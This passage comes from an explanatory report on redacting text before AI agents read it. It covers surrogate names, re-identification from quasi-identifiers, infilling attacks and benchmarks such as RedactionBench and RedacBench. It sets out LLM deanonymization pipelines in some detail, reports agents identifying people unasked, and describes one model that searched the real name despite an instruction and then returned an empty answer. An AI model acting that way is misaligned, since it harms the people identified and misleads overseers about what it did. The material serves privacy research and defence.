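Scaiano and colleagues used the 10% figure in their risk estimates only where the redactor had at least 90% recall for direct identifiers, since leaks may be easier to spot in a text that has many of them. The parrot attack recognised almost seven times that share, but nearly half of its picks were wrong, which left the attacker unsure. An attacker who can look up each name in a public register might rule out many of the wrong ones.

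### Choosing surrogates

Surrogates hide a real name only if they resemble it. Builtjes and colleagues wrote their own Dutch generator because a real Dutch name would stand out among English fakes. Stanford has used hiding in plain sight on its hospital notes. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* reports that the replacement names matched the patient's gender but not ethnicity. If most surrogates are common English names, a missed Asian name will be easier to spot, and several redactors miss Asian names more often.

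Using the same surrogate for a person throughout a document can also expose a name the redactor missed. Suppose a note mentions Sandy six times, and the redactor replaces five mentions with "Sara" but misses the sixth. A reader who sees that both names refer to the patient can guess that Sandy is the real one. Osborne and colleagues instead tried software that kept the previous surrogate half the time and otherwise drew a new one, so the mentions might read Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria, Sandy.

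They counted a document as leaking only if the real value appeared more often than the most repeated surrogate. By that definition, varying the surrogates cut the share of leaking documents from 27.1% to 0.1% when the redactor missed 0.1% of identifiers. When it missed 5%, the share fell only from 94.2% to 57.7%.

The simulation scattered misses at random, which favours this method. If a redactor misses every mention of an unusual name, changing the surrogates makes the leak worse, because the real name is the only one that stays the same. With consistent surrogates, the real name would look like any other.

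Surrogates that change between mentions also work poorly for agents. Osborne and colleagues found that modern models extracted medical information about equally well from either version, but an agent could take one patient called Sara, Ann and Maria for three people. Even with consistent surrogates, an agent that needs to call a patient may dial a fake number that belongs to a stranger. A placeholder such as [PHONE_1] avoids this because it can't be dialed.

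### Automated readers

Surrogates do protect against some automated attacks. *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* shows that an attacker could extract private information from word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, learned from doctors' notes. It recommends replacing names with other names instead of deleting them, because this hides the names the redactor missed.

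Fake identifiers offer much less protection against a simple search. The provider still receives every identifier that the redactor missed, and anyone with access to its logs can search for a known patient's name without having to tell real names from fake ones. Fake credentials would protect even less, since an attacker can try every key and see which one works.

Language models may be able to identify people even when redaction misses no identifiers. Osborne and colleagues describe an experiment in which Patsakis and Lykousas gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, short descriptions of 20 celebrities. It named the right person for 72.6% of the original descriptions and for none after surrogates replaced the identifiers. After simple changes to the instructions, it named the right person for 69.4% of the descriptions with surrogates, presumably from the facts that remained. Celebrities are much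 easier to recognise than ordinary patients, but current models are far more capable than GPT-3.

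## Identifying people from text that has been redacted

After redaction removes the direct identifiers and the name of the island, Ines Moreau's support ticket still describes the only veterinary practice on a small island and its upcoming sale to a chain. There may be a few dozen practices like hers. Once the chain announces the purchase, anyone who kept the ticket could probably find her with a web search.

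A few quasi-identifiers can narrow a text down to very few people. In a hypothetical county of 100,000 people, about 50,000 are women, and about 600 of those were born in any one year. If one resident in 2,000 is a vet, the county probably has at most one female vet born in 1981, so a note that includes those details is nearly as identifying as her name. Researchers call the number of people who fit a text *k*. *PrivMeSA* (2026), which applies this measure to messages between AI models, counts a patient as re-identifiable when *k* is 10 or less.

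An attacker can use the remaining details to infer what the redactor removed, or can search for someone who fits them.

### What a redacted note still reveals

Jiang and colleagues explain the problem with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Who a patient is affects everything in the note, along three routes:

```
identity -> listed identifiers (birth date, ZIP code) -> note
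identity -> medical facts (a pregnancy)               -> note
identity -> other facts (a hobby)                     -> note
```

Redaction cuts the last arrow on the top line and leaves the other two lines intact. The researchers give the example of a pregnant patient who loves dressage. Without her birth date and ZIP code, a reader can still infer that she is an adult woman and, because dressage is expensive, that she probably lives in a wealthy area. These inferences recover part of the redacted information. Cutting the medical line as well would mean deleting the medical content, which is why the researchers call de-identification a paradox.

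To measure the effect, they took 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and redacted them with Philter, the rule-based tool. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict six facts from the redacted text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether their area's income was above the median, and the year and month of the note. With only 1,000 training notes, the model beat chance on all six. It eventually got the patient's sex right more than 99.7% of the time, though Safe Harbor doesn't require removing it.

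Predicting the borough is a more revealing test, because Safe Harbor does require its removal. The researchers scored these predictions by AUC, which here is roughly the chance that the model rates a resident of a borough as more likely to live there than a non-resident. Guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100.

| What the model read | AUC for the patient's borough |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0 |
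| The diagnosis alone | 58.6 |
| The redacted note | 78.4 |
| The original note | 82.8 |

The small gap between the last two rows does not justify Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that most of the risk comes from content considered safe to share. A name or record number identifies a patient outright but does little to help a model guess a borough, so this test barely measures the benefit of removing it. Philter also misses some identifiers, and a remaining street or clinic name would raise the score for redacted notes. The diagnosis result avoids that problem because the model saw only the diagnosis. It is good evidence that medical facts carry information about where someone lives, but 58.6 is not far above guessing.

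The team then tried to identify individual patients. The attacker looks up the predicted facts in a patient database and picks one of the matching patients at random. The chance of success is:

(chance that the right patient is in the matching group) × (1 / size of the group)

For example, if the group contains the right patient 10% of the time and has 30 members, the attacker succeeds once in 300 tries. The attacker can list several likely boroughs instead of one. This makes the group more likely to contain the patient, but also larger. At the best setting, the model's predictions gave a 0.34% chance of identifying the patient (about one in 300). Guessing the most common value of each fact gave a 0.0091% chance (about one in 11,000).

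This calculation assumes that the attacker has a database of every patient, including their insurance and the dates of their notes. A hospital employee or a criminal with stolen records might have that, but a model provider normally wouldn't. Jiang and colleagues reply that voter lists and data breaches already expose much of this information. They also regard 0.34% as conservative, because a determined attacker would check social media instead of picking at random from the group.

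The paper then applies the 0.34% rate to all 278 million urban residents of the United States and estimates that more than 800,000 people are exposed. This estimate doesn't follow, because the rate depends on how many people the attacker has to choose among. The six facts have 5,760 possible combinations. If the database held only the roughly 17,000 patients in the test, an average combination would match about three of them. Among 278 million people it would match about 48,000, so even an attacker who predicted all six facts correctly would have almost no chance of picking the right person. More facts would narrow the group, and a full note contains far more than six.

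In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) had earlier matched whole notes to patients, without the separate predictions. They trained one neural network on redacted notes from heart-failure patients in New York and another on the patients' demographic records, so that a note and its patient's record would score highly as a pair. ClinicalBERT, the most effective of the three redactors they tested, masked more than 20% of the text. For 9% of these notes, the matching model still picked the right patient from a database of several thousand.

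That 9% is probably too high for typical notes. For each patient, the team chose the note with the most header fields, such as an address or record number, after a simpler way of choosing notes gave an accuracy of only 5%. The result also combines identification from quasi-identifiers with identification from details the redactor should have removed. In one case the model identified the only patient in the database with a particular age, gender and city, but a redactor that followed Safe Harbor would have removed the city. Like the later New York attack, this attack required patient records and a large set of training notes.

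### Filling in the blanks

Instead of predicting facts about the patient, an attacker can try to restore the missing words. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, automated this in three steps:

1. Software searches a collection of background documents for the 100 that best match the redacted text.
2. For each blank, a second search picks out the passages most likely to contain the missing words.
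3. A language model reads those passages and the text around the blank, and guesses what was there. The software inserts the guess and moves on to the next blank.

The researchers tested this on Wikipedia biographies, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer-generated clinical notes, and varied what the attacker could consult. The table shows how often a small model trained for the task filled in a blank with the exact original words.

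| What the attacker can consult | Biographies | Court judgments | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 1% | 18% |
| Related documents | 8% | 11% | 19% |
| The same, plus the originals of the other redacted texts | 10% | 14% | 42% |
| The same, plus the original of this text | 80% | 66% | 91% |

The paper's headline figure of 80% therefore applies to an attacker who already has the unredacted biography. With only related documents, the model recovered 12% of the quasi-identifiers in the court judgments and less than 1% of the direct identifiers. Even those documents gave the attacker unusual help, because they included a news article, a blog post and a court report that a language model had written about each test case. The results for court judgments don't support Charpentier and Lison's claim that modest background knowledge is enough to recover most quasi-identifiers, since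 the better of their two models scored only 48% even with credit for partly correct answers.

The jump from 19% to 42% for clinical notes is more worrying for a hospital. The 298 notes described only 85 patients, so the patient in a redacted note often also appeared in the originals of the other notes. If one unredacted note about a patient leaks, an attacker may be able to use it to fill in blanks in all of that patient's redacted notes.

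Filling in the blanks did little to help name the person. A ranking model was given a list of the 127 people in the court judgments. With the blanks left empty, it put the right name in its top ten for 28% of the judgments, compared with 8% by chance. Filling the blanks from related documents raised this to 31.5%. It reached 61% only when the attacker had the original judgment.

Charpentier and Lison strengthened the attack later that year in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*. The model reads its earlier guesses when it fills each new blank, so the order matters and an early mistake can cause later ones. They ran the attack in several orders and added up the model's confidence in each answer. If two runs guess "Ankara" with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 and a third guesses "Izmir" with 0.6, the attack chooses "Ankara" because its total is 0.9. They also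 tried a model that reasons at length before answering, which took about 25 times as long.

With both changes, the attack recovered 57% of the blanks in court judgments when the attacker had the originals, compared with 45% for the best single run without reasoning. Without the originals, recovery rose from 12% to 15%, and no version recovered more than 8% of direct identifiers. The model was small (4 billion parameters) and a larger one might do better, but more reasoning won't recover a phone number that doesn't appear in anything the attacker can read.

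### Clues to a person's sex

Ordinary words can reveal facts that redactors don't target. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (Duong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied pronouns, family terms such as "husband", and nouns for roles, which de-identification usually leaves in place. GPT-4o-mini was given de-identified patient descriptions from medical exam questions and asked for the patient's sex. On the AUC scale used above, it scored 89 on these descriptions and 98 when asked about the first person named in each of a set of de-identified court judgments. Knowing someone's sex only halves the number of candidates, but an attacker can learn it from almost every text with no extra effort.

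Replacing or deleting such words lowered the score on the patient descriptions to between 73 and 74. The remaining signal presumably comes from the medical content, which an editor can't neutralise without changing the case.

Duong and colleagues also built a deliberately bad editor to test how researchers measure privacy. It replaced words that showed a patient's sex with their opposites, such as "he" for "she". On the exam questions, GPT-4o-mini then guessed the wrong sex for most patients, so by several common measures the editor appeared to protect privacy better than any other. But the guesses were consistently wrong, so an attacker who knew about the swap could reverse them. When the researchers told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the patient's true sex rose from 25% to 77%.

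A test that counts only the attacker's correct guesses can therefore give a good score to an edit that is easy to undo, such as always swapping Leeds and York. Randomly chosen surrogates don't have this particular weakness, because there is no fixed rule to reverse.

The results of a privacy test also depend on the attacking model. Duong and colleagues compared pairs of edited texts using three model families, and switching models changed the conclusion about which text was more private in about a quarter of the comparisons. Almost all of those changes were between a clear difference and no clear difference, and only five of 504 comparisons reversed. A company that tests its redacted text against one model should still be cautious when one version appears only slightly more private than another.

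### Searching for the person

The attacks on hospital notes needed a patient database, but an attacker using a language model that can search the web can manage without one if the person described in the text has left enough traces online.

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists. It had redacted some details from them. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used one model to pick out the 24 scientists who seemed to discuss published work and another to search the web for matching publications. The second model found the right work for six of them. Some of these works were dissertations, which have a single author, while a joint paper would only narrow the search to its authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

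Research projects are easy to match because scientists describe them in specialised terms and published abstracts describe the same methods and results. The interviewer's follow-up questions also drew out details the scientists had not given at first. A support agent could do the same by asking a customer for more information about a fault.

Li reported the matches to Anthropic a day after the release. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and had been warned not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li objects that participants may have expected anonymity anyway. In the interviews with the general workforce, for instance, the interviewer promised that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Some scientists had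 criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. Anthropic's defence rests on consent, so a company can't use it for customers who never agreed to have their tickets published.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar search on 33 scientists from the same collection who had talked about past research. The agent named 11 people. The researchers judged nine correct and found that the other two conflicted with the transcripts, which gives a precision of 82%. These figures are uncertain because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants to check against.

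To get results they could check, the researchers selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and usernames, and gave the summary to an agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

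The researchers acknowledge that these profiles were much easier to identify than typical ones. People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and probably reveal more in their posts than people who are. The summaries also kept employers, universities and the names of people the user knew, none of which should appear in a medical note redacted under Safe Harbor.

### The four stages of a large-scale search

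Lermen and colleagues also tested a version that compares an anonymous text with a fixed pool of candidates, which let them measure what each stage contributes:

- Extract. A language model reads everything the person wrote and summarises the details that might identify them, such as their job, city and interests.
- Search. Software converts each whole summary, instead of each word, into an embedding and finds the candidates with the most similar ones.
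- Reason. A stronger model compares the best candidates with the anonymous profile and chooses one or none.
- Calibrate. The attack gives each match a confidence score, and the attacker discards matches below a chosen threshold.

The researchers tested this method by trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among 89,000 Hacker News users. At 99% precision, searching by embedding alone found 4.4% of the matches, and adding the reasoning stage raised this to 45.1%. An older method that compares lists of attributes, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

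Calibration matters most when few of the texts belong to people the attacker can find. Suppose an attacker processes 10,000 redacted tickets, and only 100 of the customers have a useful online presence. The attacker names 40 of those customers correctly and five wrongly. If the attacker also names someone for 1% of the other 9,900 tickets, that adds 99 false matches, and only 40 of the 144 names (28%) are right. To reduce the false matches, the attacker has to raise the confidence threshold for naming someone, which also discards some correct matches.

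Lermen and colleagues estimate that their attack would still find 9% of findable people at 90% precision if only one text in 10,000 had a match. Their data can't support this estimate, because that precision allows only about one false match per million unmatched texts, and they tested 5,000. By the rule of three, even zero false matches in 5,000 texts would be compatible with a false-match rate of 0.06%, which would bring precision below 2%.

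The evidence on larger pools of candidates is stronger. At 90% precision, the share of people found fell only from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. The amount of text mattered more. Matching Reddit users by the films they discussed in different forums found 3% of those with one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more.

This is a particular problem for agents, because they often read many documents about the same person. If the redactor uses [PERSON_1] for one customer throughout, as it should for the agent's sake, the placeholder also links every clue in those documents. Ten tickets that are each harmless alone could together identify the customer.

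### How many people can be found this way

Scientists are unusually easy to find, and both interview studies first selected those who had discussed past work. Li matched six scientists, about 5% of all 125, and Lermen and colleagues matched nine, about 7%. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) later searched all 1,250 interviews, most of them with ordinary workers, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. At a rate like that, a company with a million redacted tickets would still have tens of thousands of identifiable customers. But the interviews are long conversations about someone's work, and most tickets reveal much less.

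Other results also suggest that success at identifying people depends heavily on how much the public record contains. Lermen and colleagues cite a study by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which language models identified many people from Wikipedia text but struggled with anonymised court decisions. For *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues selected 30 ChatGPT conversations relevant to privacy from a set of 1,916, removed names, email addresses and file paths, and gave the conversations to a search agent. The agent identified one person and, for the other conversations, mostly narrowed the search to a broad group. Ko and colleagues say that such cases show identification is possible but cannot establish how often it happens.

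To measure success against known answers, Wen and Li created 822 fictional interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best combinations of model and settings each identified the person in 47–48% of the interviews. When the right person's name appeared in the search results, the models identified that person 91% of the time, so the main obstacle was finding a page about them. Three models whose weights anyone can download identified 15–28% without searching, using only what they had learned in training. Cutting off an agent's web access would therefore not fully protect people who are well known online. Wen and Li caution that everyone in this test had a public profile, so the rates do not apply to the general population.

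The person behind a stored text can also become easier to identify over time. Li thought one more scientist would probably become identifiable once a paper then under review came out.

### Agents that identify people unasked

An agent may work out who someone is while doing an ordinary task. Ko and colleagues tested this with pairs of ten-row tables, one anonymous and one with customer numbers or similar labels. Exactly one person appeared in both tables. The user asked a routine question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the shared person's two records in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. These models are more than a year old, and the tables were designed to contain a match, so the figures are mainly evidence that the behaviour occurs and varies widely between models.

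An instruction to protect privacy reduced the rates to 7% for Claude and zero for GPT-5. It also lowered the share of tasks completed, from 97% to 92% for Claude and from 87% to 77% for GPT-5.

Such instructions are less effective at controlling what an agent looks up. In one part of their test, Wen and Li told models to identify the speaker. Adding an instruction not to do so reduced average success from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already returned it. In one case the model put the person's real name into two search queries and then gave an empty answer. A company that read only the answer would think the instruction had worked, even though the search provider had received the name and details from the redacted text.

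### Removing the context as well

Since the remaining details identify people, a redactor could remove or change those too. Wen and Li compared several ways of doing this on 143 of their fictional interviews that at least one model had previously identified. People had already removed the direct identifiers by hand.

| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Average identification rate |
|---|---|---|
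| None | 0% | 75% |
| Presidio masks named entities | 0.42% | 62% |
| Presidio, then a paraphrase | 1.50% | 46% |
| A trained model finds identifying passages and removes them | 2.64% | 35% |
| A language model replaces true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34% |

After Presidio redacted the interviews, at least one of the 12 configurations tested still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them. Ordinary wording gave these people away, such as a description of a role combined with a project and a length of time, which is a combination that no list of entity types covers.

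The two most effective methods used information that a typical redactor lacks. In one, a language model inserted false details using a list of the true facts about each person. In the other, a model removed passages after learning from records of successful attacks on similar interviews. Even so, roughly a third of attempts to identify people succeeded. Some of the attacking models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person.

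These methods also reduce a text's usefulness by more than the small percentage of changed text suggests, because the passages that identify someone are often the informative ones. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a method that replaces identifying context with a less specific version. It retained 72–76% of the text's usefulness on the study's own benchmark.

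Whether an agent needs the rest depends on its task. The software firm could remove Moreau's occupation, her island and the sale from her ticket, because an engineer can repair a backup without them. But a hospital that asks an agent to review the treatment of a rare disease has to leave the disease in the notes, even if only a handful of people in the region have it.

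## Confidential information that has no fixed form

A redactor can remove every name, date and number from a document and still leave its secret readable. In this invented memo, a manufacturer's finance director tells its head of purchasing about a plan to buy one of its suppliers:

```
From Ruth Calloway to Stefan Brandt, 3 March
Harwick's board will accept £41m if we close before their loan falls due in June.
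Stop ordering valves from their main rival. We won't need a second supplier.
Say nothing at the Leeds plant until we know which shifts we are keeping.
```

Suppose a redactor finds all seven names, places, dates and sums:

```
From [PERSON_1] to [PERSON_2], [DATE_1]
[COMPANY_1]'s board will accept [AMOUNT_1] if we close before their loan falls due in [DATE_2].
Stop ordering valves from their main rival. We won't need a second supplier.
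Say nothing at the [PLACE_1] plant until we know which shifts we are keeping.
```

This redaction has 100% recall and 100% precision when counted in spans. But anyone who knows which company sent the memo, as the provider of its agent does, can still tell that the company is about to buy an indebted valve maker and will probably cut jobs at one of its plants. If only two or three firms sell the company valves, the reader can guess which one it is buying. Many redactors would leave even more of the memo readable, because neither Presidio's built-in types nor Privacy Filter's categories include company names or sums of money.

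Deleting the sentence about the board would not be enough, because the lines about the valves and the Leeds plant also hint at a deal. How much to delete depends on who will read the memo. The company's lawyers need all of it, while an agent that updates purchase orders needs only the instruction to stop buying from the rival.

### Who receives the information, and why

The idea that privacy depends on the recipient is central to contextual integrity, a theory that Nissenbaum proposed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Under this theory, sharing information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting, such as medicine, friendship or work. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum notes that people don't ask their coworkers what they earn but accept that the tax authority must know.

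To judge whether a flow of information is proper, someone has to specify five things about it. The table does this for two uses of the memo:

| | Company's lawyers | Agent that updates purchase orders |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Finance director | Head of purchasing |
| Subject | Harwick and the Leeds staff | Harwick and the Leeds staff |
| Type of information | Plan to buy a supplier | Plan to buy a supplier |
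| Recipient | Lawyers working on the deal | The agent's provider, and staff who read its logs |
| Terms on which it passes | Professional confidentiality | The provider's usual retention terms |

The memo's text is identical in both cases, so a redactor that receives only the text cannot distinguish the proper first flow from the improper second one.

Nissenbaum's theory concerns personal information, so applying it to a takeover price extends it, but researchers have begun to use it for company data. *CI-Work* (2026), for example, tests agents that work with a firm's emails and meeting transcripts.

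Diamantis's *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* collects objections that the theory does not give definite answers, including James Rule's argument that conscientious analysts could reach different conclusions from the same facts. Diamantis worries that in court this uncertainty would favour companies with better lawyers. It is also a problem for testing redactors, because measuring recall and precision requires a single list of what should be removed.

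### RedactionBench

To handle the uncertainty, *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) marks doubtful details separately. The researchers, from the networking company A10 Networks, labelled 200 documents, including tax forms, medical notes, emails, computer code and server logs. About half are based on real documents and the rest are synthetic. There are two main labels. Mandatory details, such as API keys, are unsafe to share in any setting. Contextual details may or may not be sensitive. For instance, the figures in a quarterly report may look harmless until the reader sees "DO NOT DISTRIBUTE - INTERNAL MEMO" at the top.

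The test has its own measure, the R-Score:

R-Score = coverage of mandatory details / (number of mandatory details + contextual penalties + false-positive penalties)

Coverage is the share of each mandatory detail's characters that the redactor removes. A contextual detail adds no penalty if the redactor removes all or none of it. If the redactor removes only part, the penalty is the share left behind. Removing a stretch of ordinary text adds a penalty of 1, or 2 if the stretch fills the whole gap between two marked details.

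In this invented example, the second line shows what a redactor left of the first:

```
Password wren5821, account 20417733. Harwick Valves will take £41m.
Password wren[...], account [...]. [...] Valves [...] take £41m.
```

The redactor removed half of the password, half of the company's name, and the word "will", which it mistook for a first name.

| Detail | Label | Share removed | Added to top | Added to bottom |
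|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20417733 | Mandatory | All | 1 | 1 |
| wren5821 | Mandatory | Half | 0.5 | 1 |
| Harwick Valves | Contextual | Half | 0 | 0.5 |
| £41m | Contextual | None | 0 | 0 |
| will | Ordinary text | All | 0 | 1 |

The score is 1.5 / 3.5, or 0.43. If the redactor had kept "will", it would have scored 1.5 / 2, or 0.75, whether it removed the company and the price completely or left them untouched. A redactor that removed only the password and the account number would score a perfect 1, even though the whole deal would still be readable.

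Redacting contextual details can add to the R-Score only in documents that have no mandatory details, and even then the formula excludes any detail the redactor left unchanged. A tool that removed one of ten unconnected contextual details and left the other nine would score 1. The R-Score is therefore a reasonable measure of how cleanly a tool removes obvious secrets, but a high score is not evidence that the tool would keep an acquisition confidential.

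Brynjólfsson and colleagues tested 35 published models, two of which turned out to be identical. They had the large language models edit each document with a file-editing tool, which worked better than free-form prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.71, and the other three large language models scored between 0.56 and 0.66. The paper reports 0.58 for both Privacy Filter and the best BERT-type model, but its detailed results show that these are the same model. The next-best model that labels tokens scored 0.46.

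| Type of document | Claude Opus 4.6 | Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Business operations, such as payslips and shipping labels | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Financial | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Medical | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Emails | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Legal | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Computer code | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Server logs | 0.44 | 0.23 |

Privacy Filter did slightly better than Claude on legal documents and code, though it is a far smaller model. Newer large models have come out since these tests, so the gap may have changed.

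### How far people agree

The researchers also asked 85 university graduates in the United States to redact passages from the non-technical documents. On the 48 documents used to compare people with models, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81, the participants 0.77 and Privacy Filter 0.64.

Brynjólfsson and colleagues conclude that the best models outperform the average person, but they calculated the human score from the majority decision on each character rather than averaging individual scores. The participants were not trained redactors, and they lost points mainly by removing too much and marking boundaries imprecisely. The team also used language models to help label the longer documents, which may have favoured similar models in the comparison. A lead of 0.04 on this measure is weak evidence that a model could replace a company's own reviewers.

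Individual participants' decisions are more informative. On average, they removed mandatory details 89.4% of the time and left ordinary text alone 94.1% of the time, as the labels required. They removed contextual details 47.7% of the time. The label for contextual details allows either choice, so this figure only shows how often people chose to redact, although the paper's abstract treats it as a failure to agree with the labels.

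A better measure of disagreement is how often two people made different choices about the same detail. This happened 33% of the time for contextual details, 18% for mandatory ones and 10% for ordinary text. Random choices would have differed half the time, so people did agree to some extent on which contextual details were sensitive. But some people removed nearly every contextual detail, while others removed hardly any.

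These differences make recall depend on whose list a tester uses. Suppose a document has 20 contextual details. A cautious lawyer would remove 18 of them, while a sales manager would remove four. If a redactor removes ten of the lawyer's 18, including all four of the manager's, its recall is 56% by the lawyer's list and 100% by the manager's. Neither list contains a mistake that a second reader could correct. In the Oxford hospital study by Kuo and colleagues, by contrast, every disagreement came from an oversight.

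Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, asked 677 people and 13 language models to rate texts on a five-point scale according to how private they were. The people generally agreed little with one another. The models' ratings were close to the average human rating but much further from individual people's ratings. A model that has learned the average view could therefore be a poor substitute for the few people responsible for a particular secret.

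Some of the disagreement in RedactionBench may come from missing information rather than different values. Participants judged what was sensitive given the type of document, and Brynjólfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out wider context such as a user's request. One participant may have imagined a colleague reading the text and another a stranger. In *Position* (2025), Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that a judgement is inconclusive if it leaves out any of contextual integrity's five elements. If so, people might agree much more once they knew who would receive the document and why, though RedactionBench did not test this.

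### Removing facts under a written policy

A written policy can supply some of the missing information. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026), a separate test despite its similar name, gives models a text and a policy on what to remove. Its 187 policies range from a narrow rule to keep instructors' names confidential to broad rules covering business strategy. Its 514 texts are 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, and 36 student essays.

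The researchers broke the texts down into 8,053 propositions instead of marking spans. A proposition is a single fact that a reader could infer. For example, if someone writes about attending a meeting at a company, one proposition might be that the writer works there. For the acquisition memo, the propositions would include "the company plans to buy Harwick" and "Harwick has a loan due in June". A language model drafted the propositions and marked which ones broke which policies, and two people then corrected its work.

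After a redactor has processed a text, another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, assesses whether each proposition can still be inferred from the result. The security score is the share of sensitive propositions that can no longer be inferred, and the utility score is the share of the others that still can. A redactor gets no credit for deleting a company's name if GPT-4.1-mini can still infer the deal from the rest.

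The researchers compared masking, rewriting and iterative redaction. In masking, a model replaces sensitive words and phrases. In rewriting, it first lists everything that breaks the policy, then replaces those details with more general descriptions. In one Enron email recommending an employee for an award, it changed "the pipeline explosion" to "operational challenges" and removed the detail that she often arrived before 4 a.m. In iterative redaction, the model rewrites its own output one or more times to remove more sensitive information.

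| Redactor | Sensitive facts removed | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, masking | 39% | 80% |
| GPT-5, one rewrite | 72% | 49% |
| GPT-5, two rewrites | 77% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini, two rewrites | 81% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one rewrite | 60% | 69% |
| The researchers, by hand, keeping the most | 63% | 85% |
| The researchers, by hand, removing the most | 73% | 58% |

Masking removed only 36–52% of sensitive facts across the 11 models, so a stronger model did not help much. Rewriting removed more, but the most secure version also lost 62% of the facts it should have kept, which would leave an agent little to summarise. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may manage the tradeoff better.

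The manual results suggest that some of this loss is avoidable. When the researchers removed 63% of the sensitive facts by hand, they lost only 15% of the other facts. GPT-5-mini removed the same share of sensitive facts with a single rewrite but lost 43% of the others. The researchers had built the test themselves, though, so an ordinary employee would probably not do as well. Even their most thorough manual redaction left 27% of the sensitive facts in place, according to the judge.

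Jeon and colleagues also found that 3.4% of the facts in texts rewritten by GPT-4.1 had no support in the originals, and an agent would have no reason to doubt them. In another experiment, GPT-4.1-nano removed 55% of the sensitive facts when it received each text a few sentences at a time, compared with 64% when it received the whole text at once. It also kept more of the non-sensitive facts, so part of the change was lighter redaction overall, but they point out that some sentences look sensitive only in light of what comes later. A redactor that cleans each message as it arrives likewise cannot use later messages to judge earlier ones.

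### When a fact counts as removed

All these scores depend on the model that acts as judge. Jeon and colleagues took the texts that GPT-4.1 had redacted and had five different models judge them. The table shows four of the five:

| Judge | Masking: sensitive facts removed | Masking: other facts kept | Two rewrites: sensitive facts removed | Two rewrites: other facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 32% | 86% | 49% | 78% |
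| GPT-4.1-mini | 36% | 82% | 77% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 42% | 92% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 37% | 97% | 19% |

The same masked texts could therefore be rated mostly safe or mostly unsafe, depending on the judge. Every judge ranked the methods in the same order, so RedacBench is still useful for comparing them. It is much less useful for estimating how much sensitive information a company's redactor would leave in.

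The researchers found that stronger models were stricter about what counts as inferable. This could matter a great deal for the acquisition memo, which reads "[COMPANY_1]'s board will accept [AMOUNT_1]" after masking. A strict judge could decide that the text no longer reveals that "the company plans to buy Harwick" because it doesn't name Harwick, while a lenient judge could decide that it still does because it describes a purchase. The lenient judgment is safer here, since a competitor would find the news valuable even without the name. For a patient's diagnosis, the strict judgment might be more sensible, because removing the name may be enough to protect the patient.

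Jeon and colleagues checked their chosen judge and found low error rates. It missed 1.45% of propositions in the original texts and wrongly found 2.62% in texts with the supporting evidence removed. But the check covered only easy cases, where a fact is plainly present or absent, and not the partly redacted text on which the judges disagree. The emails are also public, so a judge may have memorised the originals in training and may report a fact as inferable when the redacted text no longer supports it.

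Specific questions may be easier to score. A poster from the AI Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation at the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes a test in which one model redacts a document under a rule such as "chemical compound names are confidential". Another model then answers multiple-choice questions about the missing information. If each question has four options, a model that has learned nothing should get about a quarter right, and a higher score means that information has leaked. For the memo, one question could be whether the company is planning a purchase, a lawsuit, a new factory or a share sale. The poster does not report a leakage rate.

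### Whether a policy settles what to remove

Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues (2026), employees of the IT services company Mphasis, report the most favourable result for written policies. In *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning*, they trained a small language model to apply redaction rules written in ordinary language to material such as client details, internal methods and project risks. A risk officer could instruct it to remove payment terms from business documents but leave them in legal ones. For each removal, the model outputs the rule it applied and a reason, so a reviewer can check whether the model misapplied the rule or the rule was badly written.

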